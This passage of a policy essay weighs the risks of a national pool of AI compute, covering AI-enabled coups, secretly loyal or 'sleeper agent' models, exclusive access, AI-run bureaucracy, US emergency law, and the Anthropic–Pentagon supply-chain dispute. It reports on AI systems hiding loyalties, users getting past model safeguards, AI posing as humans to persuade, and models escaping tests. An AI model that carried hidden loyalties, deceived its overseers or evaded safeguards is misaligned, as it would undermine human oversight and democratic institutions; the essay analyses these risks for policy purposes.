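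The same approach could work for tracing an intrusion or searching for a treatment for a new disease. Getting compute quickly would matter more than getting a large amount, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face can be over within days. Companies and agencies would have to agree in advance on who could make a request, which jobs qualified and when the priority expired. Continuous military work would need a different arrangement, but a reserve like the one Lehane proposed could handle much of it while companies kept the rest of the compute.

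The main constraint on fixing software flaws may be testing and installing the repairs, rather than chips. Someone has to check that each repair works, and then every hospital and power company has to install it, often on old machines they can't easily switch off. A pool ten times larger would do little to speed up this work.

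## How a leader could turn pooled compute against the constitution

The chips that could help repair a country's software could also run AI that does much of its government's work. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and experts to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse to help a leader who wants to rule illegally. If AI did their jobs, fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

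### Why leaders need supporters

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) formalized this dependence in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, as what is now known as selectorate theory. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. W includes a large share of the voters in a democracy, but may be only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

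Selectorate theory predicts that leaders with a small winning coalition will buy support with private rewards, while leaders with a large one will put more effort into good public policy. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. A coalition of 1,000 people could receive $1 million each, but a coalition of 50 million would get only $20 each, so the leader would do better to spend the money on roads or schools that they all use. A large selectorate also helps a leader with a small coalition, because it supplies replacements for any supporter who threatens to leave.

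A leader who has stopped relying on votes still needs people to run the army and the state, but AI could reduce the number needed. If AI could do a general's job, the leader could also easily replace the general, who would then have little bargaining power.

Critics have challenged the theory's evidence and its concepts. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found omitted variable bias in the statistical method of a later book on the theory, so effects attributed to W may come from other features of democracy. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful the two concepts are in authoritarian systems whose formal institutions are missing or unimportant. A country in the middle of a coup is in much the same position, so nobody could measure W exactly.

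The worry about AI assumes only that rulers depend on somebody's cooperation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. He thinks a government with powerful enough AI could have replaced the people who wouldn't cooperate.

### Openly loyal systems

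Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out three ways AI could make a coup easier, which it calls singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. The paper concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons, which is far beyond what existed when they wrote it.

Singular loyalty means openly building AI systems to obey one leader instead of the law or an institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. As a result, the robots obey some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

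Designers currently build military AI only to follow instructions and rely on human operators to keep its use legal. That makes sense as long as humans operate it. Davidson told AXRP that the American Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but that he wasn't confident its text would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president.

A national pool would give the president enough compute to run AI systems loyal to the president throughout the government. It could also remove a supplier that might object, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials in a government project could still resign or complain, but they couldn't withhold the models.

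A president could also get personally loyal AI systems without pooled compute, however, by finding a more willing company or using a model whose weights are public. Davidson thinks this route wouldn't require better AI than everyone else has, because the president would mainly have to overcome political opposition to the purchase. Pooled compute also wouldn't supply robots. Whether the government ends up with AI loyal to one person probably depends more on the rules for what the army and the agencies may buy than on who controls the chips.

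### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve an institution but serves one person or group. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is the most likely person to want one, since a president can often demand loyalty openly. If AI systems had replaced the project's researchers, its head could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could then do the same to its successor. The army might eventually buy systems with a secret loyalty planted years earlier.

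Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, to show that such deception is possible. But Forethought says it is still basic and easy to discover. It also takes a lot of technical work, so a developer would find it very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed.

Pooling compute would make a hidden loyalty in an AI system harder to find. If one project were far ahead, outside auditors would have weaker AI and less expertise than the people they were checking. Every agency would also depend on the same supplier, so a single hidden loyalty could spread through the whole government. Davidson suggests that with two independent developers, one company's system could operate a military robot while the other's could shut it down.

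The person running the pool could also overthrow the leader who created it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government puts a Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of all frontier AI development, and he makes the project's systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. A president who took this risk seriously would have a selfish reason to want outsiders to inspect the project.

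But the ability to hide a loyalty comes from control over training and inspection, which the head of a private company may already have. Davidson also described obstacles to such a plot in an interview on the AXRP podcast. Old copies of a model and records of its training might survive until someone invented a test that exposed the plot. An automated army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and a secretly loyal model would have to corrupt enough of them while contractors and military security staff checked the designs.

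Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested another deterrent. If a company can train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else, the company's head should worry that the model is also hiding something from the company. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests secret from the model and still have good reason to trust it. He agreed that companies worried about losing control of their AI would hesitate to deploy it throughout the armed forces, and that this would make a coup less likely.

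Hidden loyalties could also develop without a plot. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that firms whose fortunes depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. An administration that evaluates AI models could end up with models that favour it even if no official asked for them. Nvidia's board had reason to care about the president's wishes even though the company had many customers. A contractor whose only frontier customer was a government pool would have even more reason to care.

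### Exclusive access

A pool would increase the danger of exclusive access more than any other. Davidson points out that an AI company has such access by default, because it can use its best models before anyone else. A head of state would have to intervene substantially in AI development to get the same advantage, and creating a national pool would be such an intervention.

A merger that put the United States only about 11 months further ahead of China could give the project a much larger lead over domestic competitors, because they would lose their frontier chips. The government's opponents could use only models the project released, older models, or whatever they could get from abroad.

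People outside the project might wait a long time for its best models. Forethought notes that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and it expects them to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public. If AI began to speed up AI research, a delay of a few months could leave outsiders with far weaker models. Access could also narrow within the project. Senior officials could demand unmonitored use of the best models on security grounds, and automation could replace the researchers who now need those models for their work.

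A leader with this advantage could use AI to look for weaknesses in the constitution, plan campaigns and anticipate opponents' moves. How much AI would help is uncertain. Davidson told AXRP that he was surprised by an experiment in which AI posted arguments on Reddit and scored among the most persuasive users, though he was recalling the results from memory. Filan thought the University of Zurich researchers who ran it probably wouldn't publish their study, because they had broken the forum's rules by letting AI pose as people.

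Davidson sees less evidence that AI is skilled at political strategy. A model can check its answer to a coding problem at once, but learning from a political plan is much harder because the results appear years later and have many causes. He therefore expects strategic ability to arrive after ability in coding and mathematics. He also doubts that exclusive access would be enough for a coup unless AI became extraordinarily powerful. A leader would more likely use that access to plan how to put loyal systems into the army and the agencies.

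### Sudden coups and gradual ones

In a military coup, part of the armed forces suddenly takes power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by soldiers or other elites between 1950 and 2010, but says militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

A coup doesn't need the support of most of the army. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A small group can succeed if everyone else believes it already has. Davidson draws on Singh's book and thinks the same could be true of an automated army. If 10 percent of its systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during the confusion, the plotters might win.

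Executive aggrandisement is slower, and there may be no single day on which democracy ends. An elected leader weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks step by step, often by lawful means. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

Forethought describes a hypothetical case in which a pool speeds up this process. A head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency, citing national security, and gets sole use of its abilities in law, persuasion and political strategy. The ruling party wins elections by landslides, and the government targets its opponents with lawsuits. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, no institution is strong enough to resist.

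A pool seems more dangerous as an aid to aggrandisement than to a military coup. An elected leader would command it lawfully from the first day and could start with software instead of waiting for robot soldiers. Generals would first have to take control of the pool, although that would be easier if the defence department ran it. Aggrandisement could also make a later use of force easier, since a leader who had weakened the legislature would have less trouble buying weapons designed to obey the leader personally.

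### Twenty million agents

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many officials a pool could replace. Assume that it has a million chips, that each chip produces 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and that one AI agent uses 50 tokens a second. The pool could then run

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 million agents at once.

The American federal bureaucracy has nearly 3 million employees, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). About 15 percent of the agents would match that number. Each agent could also work all 168 hours of the week, roughly four times as many as an official who works 40.

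All three inputs are assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them. If a larger model produced 100 tokens a second on each chip, the pool could run only 2 million agents. Forethought suggests an AI company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies by 2030, but it assumes that AI will by then use computation as efficiently as the human brain.

OpenAI alone used the equivalent of more than a million chips at the end of 2025, so a leader would not need a national pool to run millions of agents. The greater worry is that a pool could leave other people with too few chips to run many agents of their own.

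The number of agents greatly overstates what they could do. An agent that got each step right 95 percent of the time would finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20), and somebody would have to find the errors. Twenty million copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they couldn't check one another as well as 20 million different people could.

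Much government work also requires more than producing text. An agent can draft a tax demand, but the demand has no legal force unless someone with authority issues it. Nor can an agent arrest a suspect or inspect a bridge. If agents filed ten times as many lawsuits, the courts would still have the same number of judges to hear them. A leader could get round some of these limits by giving the agents legal powers, but the change would be visible, and legislators and judges could oppose it.

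### Control of the whole bureaucracy

Agents could be useful to a leader without replacing anyone. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, argues that AI could let presidents direct officials far more closely than they can now. Many American conservatives hold the unitary executive theory, under which the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein says the Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but that no president could put it fully into practice, because one person can't supervise 400 agencies, and officials can delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants.

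*Personnel is Policy*, a study of American regulations, shows that officials' politics affect their work. Career officials who don't share the president's politics often oversee even important new rules. These rules take longer to complete, draw more criticism from the public and are more likely to be challenged in court. The study is good evidence that disagreement slows a president down, but it doesn't show that the same officials would stop an illegal order.

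Rozenshtein imagines AI serving as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, with a model that learns the president's preferences from speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check every memo and recommendation. A president can now follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely, but with such a model, he or she could in effect have an opinion on every permit to build on a wetland.

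Rozenshtein sees the beginnings of this in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In 2025 it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. It later asked employees to list what they had done each week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein warns that the government could use the same tools to look for signs of disloyalty. Meta couldn't have stopped the government from using Llama 2, because anyone can download it.

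This kind of monitoring needs little compute. If each of 3 million employees sends and receives 20,000 tokens of messages a day, the total is 60 billion tokens. A chip that processes 1,000 tokens a second can read about 86 million a day, so about 700 chips could read them all. On the same assumptions, about 79,000 chips could read the messages of all 340 million Americans. Limits on the government's access to messages would therefore protect people much better than limits on its compute.

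Rozenshtein also describes how AI could expand the president's powers, as well as control over how officials use them. Frequent AI attacks could turn emergency powers into permanent ones. Automated enforcement could let the government punish every small offence, although Congress set many penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue only serious cases. The government could also send each citizen personalised propaganda, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict its own speech. In national security, secret AI systems could finish an operation before Congress heard of it.

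He says all of this is possible with existing AI or will be within a few years. His examples are less certain than that suggests, because courts might well reject some of the legal arguments he expects presidents to make. A leader who wanted to stay in power would also gain more from having AI find everyone's offences and then prosecuting only opponents than from punishing everyone equally.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains how replacing government employees with AI would remove checks on a leader. Employees who refuse to break the law have some protection from dismissal, and those who obey an illegal order risk prosecution under a later president. An AI system would have neither reason to refuse. Employees also revealed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but developers would build government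 AI to keep secrets. A leader might therefore give AI the most controversial jobs.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, a federal inventory from April 2026 listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818. These totals show wide interest, but not how many of the systems influence important decisions.

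The people who trained the AI might gain control instead of the president. Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to argue that rulers can keep their formal authority while real power passes to the administrators between them and the state. AI could have the same effect by making failures harder to see without making them rarer. A president who governed through a model would depend on the people who trained it and decided what it reported. If they all worked for a single national project, the president would have no independent model to compare it with.

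### Force, refusal and the spread of AI

One objection is that a leader would still need soldiers or robots to occupy a parliament, and no country has a robot army that could replace its soldiers. Forethought replies that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, and that automated factories might one day build weapons quickly and in secret. Davidson himself told AXRP that a coup with secretly built weapons relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

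Until robots can do physical work reliably, a pool of compute will depend on technicians to repair the machines, power companies to supply electricity and guards to keep intruders out. Any of these groups could interrupt an attempted coup. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that a leader could stage a sudden AI-enabled coup in the near future, but a weaker reason to doubt the risk of aggrandisement, because a leader can use lawsuits, dismissals and propaganda for years before needing force.

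AI systems might refuse to help. Companies train their models to turn down harmful requests and monitor how customers use them. But Forethought warns that a determined user can get past these safeguards, and that some employees have access to "helpful-only" models with very few safeguards. Whoever controls a model can also weaken its safeguards, as OpenAI did for its hacking tests, so safeguards protect better against an ordinary user than against the head of a national project.

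Even a model that sincerely tried to follow the law would need to know what the law was, and in a constitutional crisis the president, Congress and the courts may all claim to be acting legally. Davidson suggests that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its justices acted in good faith. Filan worries that AI could enforce the law so rigidly that it prevents good illegal acts, such as the American colonies' break with Britain.

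A leader couldn't fully rely on AI to obey, either. A president who gave control of the army to systems like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's tests might seize power and then lose it to them. This risk should discourage a careful leader but wouldn't stop a reckless one.

Another objection is that AI abilities spread quickly. If free models trail the best American ones by only a few months, as Schneier and Sanders say, a leader couldn't keep any one model's abilities exclusive for long. But that lag is between free models and ones that companies have released, and a secret government model could be further ahead.

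Compute would still make a large difference if both sides had the same model. On the earlier assumptions, a government with a million chips could run 20 million agents, while an opposition party with 1,000 chips could run 20,000. The opposition also couldn't install its AI in the army or the tax office. Free models would help journalists and lawyers spot abuses but would be a poor substitute for chips or legal authority.

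Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. That is some reason to doubt that one will happen, especially since mature democracies have been so resistant to military coups. It isn't strong evidence about the future, because the AI that Forethought describes has never existed. Davidson also knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own weapons to seize power. He thinks this is partly because weapons need soldiers to operate them and partly because governments buy from several manufacturers. AI could remove the need for soldiers, and pooling compute could leave the government with only one AI supplier.

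### How likely such a coup is

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligence and that their heads will use it to gain some influence. He is less sure that any of them would plant a secret loyalty in the AI, or that it would work.

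To illustrate his estimate, Davidson supposes two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance. Multiplying them gives 16 percent, somewhat above his figure. At 30 percent each, the result would be 9 percent, and at 20 percent only 4 percent, so modest changes in either guess greatly affect the result. He then wonders whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or the president could attempt a coup. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be 19 percent.

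Davidson gave no time limit for his estimate, and the steps he described fit a company head better than a president with a national pool. The estimate mainly shows that someone who has studied the subject closely considers the danger serious but unlikely. It doesn't show how much a pool would add to the risk. Davidson still prefers several well-regulated projects, but he thinks a very carefully designed central one could bring the risk below its present level, because so little restrains AI companies now.

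## What the law lets a government take, and when courts have stopped it

An American president who wanted a national pool of compute, whether to defend the country or to stay in office, would first have to get the chips from the companies that own them. No federal statute provides for such a pool. The government would have to rely on laws written for steel, railways and telephones, or ask Congress for a new one. Some existing laws could give the government much of a data centre's computing time. It is doubtful that they cover model weights, and more doubtful that they let officials change the conditions a company sets on the use of its AI.

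### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in use. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Title III funds new production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII covers definitions and agreements with industry.

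Title I matters most for a pool because, beyond priority orders, it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, a trivial sum for Google, but its managers also face up to a year in prison.

Data-centre capacity fits the act's definition of facilities fairly well. The definition covers buildings and services relating to their use, which probably includes renting time on the chips inside. To ration chips across the civilian market, the president would also have to find that they were scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires it only for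 control of the civilian market. A president could probably make the finding when buyers are waiting months for chips, and judges rarely second-guess such findings.

Model weights are a harder case. The act's definition of materials includes technical information "ancillary to" their use, and a government lawyer could argue that this covers weights. The company would reply that the weights are its main asset, not ancillary to something else, and that the government's right to buy first doesn't include a right to copy.

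The government would have the most trouble overriding a supplier's terms of use. Under the regulations for priority orders, a supplier may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. A model retrained to drop its restrictions is arguably a new product. A priority order might get the Pentagon its copy of Claude sooner, but it probably couldn't force Anthropic to supply a version without those restrictions.

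The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and Biden's 2023 reporting rules for large training runs relied on this power. Officials planning a pool would need to know where the chips were, but a reporting requirement wouldn't transfer any chips to the pool.

Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act could do much more. Companies that join one get a defence against antitrust suits if the attorney general finds that no option less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Trump used this part of the act for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. If the leading AI companies agreed to combine their compute under such an agreement, the government would take nothing by force and no owner would have a reason to sue.

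How far these powers reach depends on what counts as national defence. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, criticises administrations of both parties for repeatedly widening the term to subsidise favoured industries. In April 2026 Trump declared natural gas processing essential to national defence, and the case for frontier AI would be easier to make.

### An expiry date a week away

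Most of the act's powers are temporary. In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended several authorities, including defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), sets the new expiry date at 11 December 2026. Congress might use another short extension to carry funding and other expiring programmes into January or March 2027, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

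Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new contracts with a priority rating. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they may still place orders under umbrella contracts that already have one. A government that had signed a large umbrella contract for compute might therefore still have its orders filled ahead of other customers'. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that the power to make voluntary agreements doesn't expire, and neither does the rule that protects companies from lawsuits when they obey an order under the act.

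The expiry date gives Congress unusual leverage because it can end the priority and allocation powers by doing nothing, whereas repealing a power with no expiry date may require overriding a veto. If Congress passes only a short extension this month, the new Democratic majorities could demand limits on the use of the act for AI before renewing it. But the armed forces also use the act to get missiles, and letting it lapse would make that harder.

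A House committee has voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would renew the act until 2031. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would do little to stop a president who wanted a pool, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill's time limit might do more. In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in March, control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market would end after a year, with a 180-day extension if the president told Congress it was essential.

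The same bill, H.R. 7688, would loosen Title III. Congress must now pass a law before the government spends more than $50 million on purchases and similar incentives to fix one industrial shortfall. The bill would only require the government to notify Congress of spending over $100 million. It would therefore be harder for a president to ration private chips for years, but easier to pay for new public ones.

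### Other emergency laws

A US conscription law from 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces. It applies to goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, so it fits a missile factory much better than a data centre that runs AI services for the public.

The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities, with compensation, after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. That power could cover the cables into a data centre, but it would be hard to argue that it extends to the chips.

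The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president respond to threats from abroad by freezing foreign-owned property or blocking deals with foreigners. This might affect a data centre with foreign investors, but not one that Americans own and use. In February 2026, about a year after Trump began using the act to impose tariffs, the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't authorise them. The Court would probably also reject a president's claim that the act authorises a compute pool.

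A government could also control AI compute through its electricity supply. The Energy Department can order power plants to keep running in an emergency, and it used this power on a Michigan coal plant that was about to close. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against the government, struck the order down and on 4 December 2026 declined to reconsider (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). Judges will evidently question whether an emergency justifies an order, but this refusal came more than 18 months after the department first told the plant to stay open, in May 2025.

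| Legal route | Data-centre capacity | Model weights | A company's terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Yes, for defence work | Use of the model, but probably no copy | Probably not |
| Allocation orders | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Information demands | Location and size only | Probably not | Could reveal them, not change them |
| Voluntary agreements | If the owners agree | If the owners agree | If the owners agree |
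| 1948 draft law | Only on a strained reading | Doubtful | No |
| Communications Act | Network links, probably not chips | No | No |
| 1977 emergency powers act | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | No |
| New act of Congress | Yes, with compensation | Yes, with compensation | Probably, within limits set by free speech |

### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market price, when it takes private property for public use. This requirement rarely prevents a seizure, because the government can take the property first and leave the owner to sue for the money.

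The US government would still owe companies compensation if it took control of their chips but left them with legal title. During the Second World War, it seized coal mines to keep them working through labour disputes and left the existing managers in place. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was still a taking and made the government cover losses caused by its wage orders.

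Compensating owners for a pool of compute would be expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a million of them would cost $17.5 billion a year (1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × $2). The five largest frontier developers were using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would cost about $107 billion a year. Congress wouldn't necessarily vote on this spending, because a standing fund pays most court judgments against the federal government. Compensation therefore restrains a president less than it seems to, although few would want to defend a bill that large.

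Companies could probably claim compensation for their weights as well, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Setting the amount would be difficult, since a leading model might be worth tens of billions of dollars one month and much less after a rival released a better one.

Companies that rent their compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, have weaker protection. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for the year, and a customer, Omnia, lost a contract to buy some of it below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A court might treat a long lease of a particular data centre more generously than a promise of cloud computing. But if the government took chips that Anthropic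 was renting from Google, Google could be paid for them while Anthropic got nothing. Under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic couldn't sue Google for breaking the contract either.

### Railways and metals

American governments have taken control of whole industries before, and the courts have mostly allowed it when Congress had authorized it. In December 1917, with freight trains backed up for miles, President Wilson took over the railways under a power Congress had granted the year before. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. The Supreme Court upheld federal control in 1919 over the objections of states that set their own freight rates. The owners got their lines back on 1 March 1920.

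Chips would lose much more of their value than a railway over 26 months of government use, because they go out of date quickly. The government could also keep the models it had trained on them. A law that returned the hardware on a fixed date, as Congress's law did with the railways, would need a separate rule for the model weights.

The War Production Board of 1942 to 1945 is a closer parallel, because it rationed scarce inputs without owning the factories that used them. Officials began with priority ratings, but the military gave so many orders the top rating that the rating no longer guaranteed delivery. In 1943 the Board switched to allotting fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. Each quarter the army, navy and other agencies stated their needs, and a committee divided the expected supply among them. The agencies then divided their shares among their contractors, who passed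 part on to their own suppliers.

A compute board could divide chip-hours in much the same way. It would probably run into the same problem with ratings, since every agency would call its own AI work urgent. It would have one advantage over its predecessor, because a chip can be reassigned when a job ends, unlike steel that has been built into a tank. But that also makes the power easier to abuse, since the board could cut off a user in seconds and give the capacity to someone else.

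Wartime judges did little to limit this kind of power. When a fuel dealer in Washington, L. P. Steuart & Bro., broke the rationing rules, officials barred it from receiving oil to sell for most of 1944. The company argued that Congress had never authorised this punishment. The Supreme Court upheld the ban as a lawful way to allocate oil, since a dealer who ignored the rules might waste it. A compute board could give the same justification for cutting off an AI company, even if its real objection was to the company's politics.

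### Why Truman lost the steel mills

Unlike Wilson and the War Production Board, President Truman had no statutory authority when he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952. A strike was hours away, and Truman feared that it would cut off weapons for troops in Korea. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

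In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after his order. He gave the mills back at once, and the strike went ahead.

Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ties a president's power to what Congress has done. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president is in a "zone of twilight", as Jackson called it, where the outcome may depend on events. A president who acts against Congress's expressed or implied will has the least power, and must show that the constitution gives the president alone the authority to act.

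If Congress passed a law that let the president seize data centres, their owners could dispute the compensation or whether a particular order fitted the law, but they would have little chance of stopping the seizure as a whole.

Without such a law, the companies would point out that Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953 but kept the powers over priorities and allocation. That looks like a decision to let presidents direct production but not take property, which would put a seizure in the class where Jackson considered presidential power weakest. The government would reply that Congress has been silent about data centres. That argument has some chance, because in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Court treated a long history of congressional acquiescence as support for a president's settlement with Iran. A claim that the president can seize chips as commander-in-chief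 would be weaker, since Jackson wrote that the title puts the president in charge of the armed forces, not the country's industries.

A careful president would avoid the word "seizure" and issue an allocation order under the Defense Production Act, claiming to act with Congress's approval. The case would then depend on how much he took. An order for 60 percent of a data centre's hours for six months looks like allocation, but taking all of its hours indefinitely, with officials choosing the research, looks much more like the power that lapsed in 1953.

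The *Youngstown* ruling was also possible only because the steel companies opposed the seizure and sued. In *AI 2027*, the AI companies' leaders take payments and agree not to go to court. Voters who feared the pool would usually lack standing to sue, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a specific injury, not just a general worry about the Constitution.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

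The government can pressure an AI company without taking its property, as Anthropic found in 2026. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to the company's court petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier company to put models on classified networks. That September, the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

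In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop those two limits. It also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to defence and the second that it was unsafe to use. The Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court has decided whether the act can override a company's terms of use.

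On 27 February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting chips to Anthropic. The formal measures in March were narrower. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon had to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, and that contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work.

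The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful because the statute covered sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

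In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by 2–1. This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the usual notice and chance to respond, but the majority thought that these would not have changed its decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in ABC News'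 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon has a fair point that an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that might switch off a function during a war, and any customer may stop buying a product that doesn't do what it wants. But the ruling also covers what contractors use in their Pentagon work. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them. Anthropic said in its 13 October petition that this reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

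That petition asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

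For now, Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's both stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work, but other federal agencies can still use it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Yet the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks broke down.

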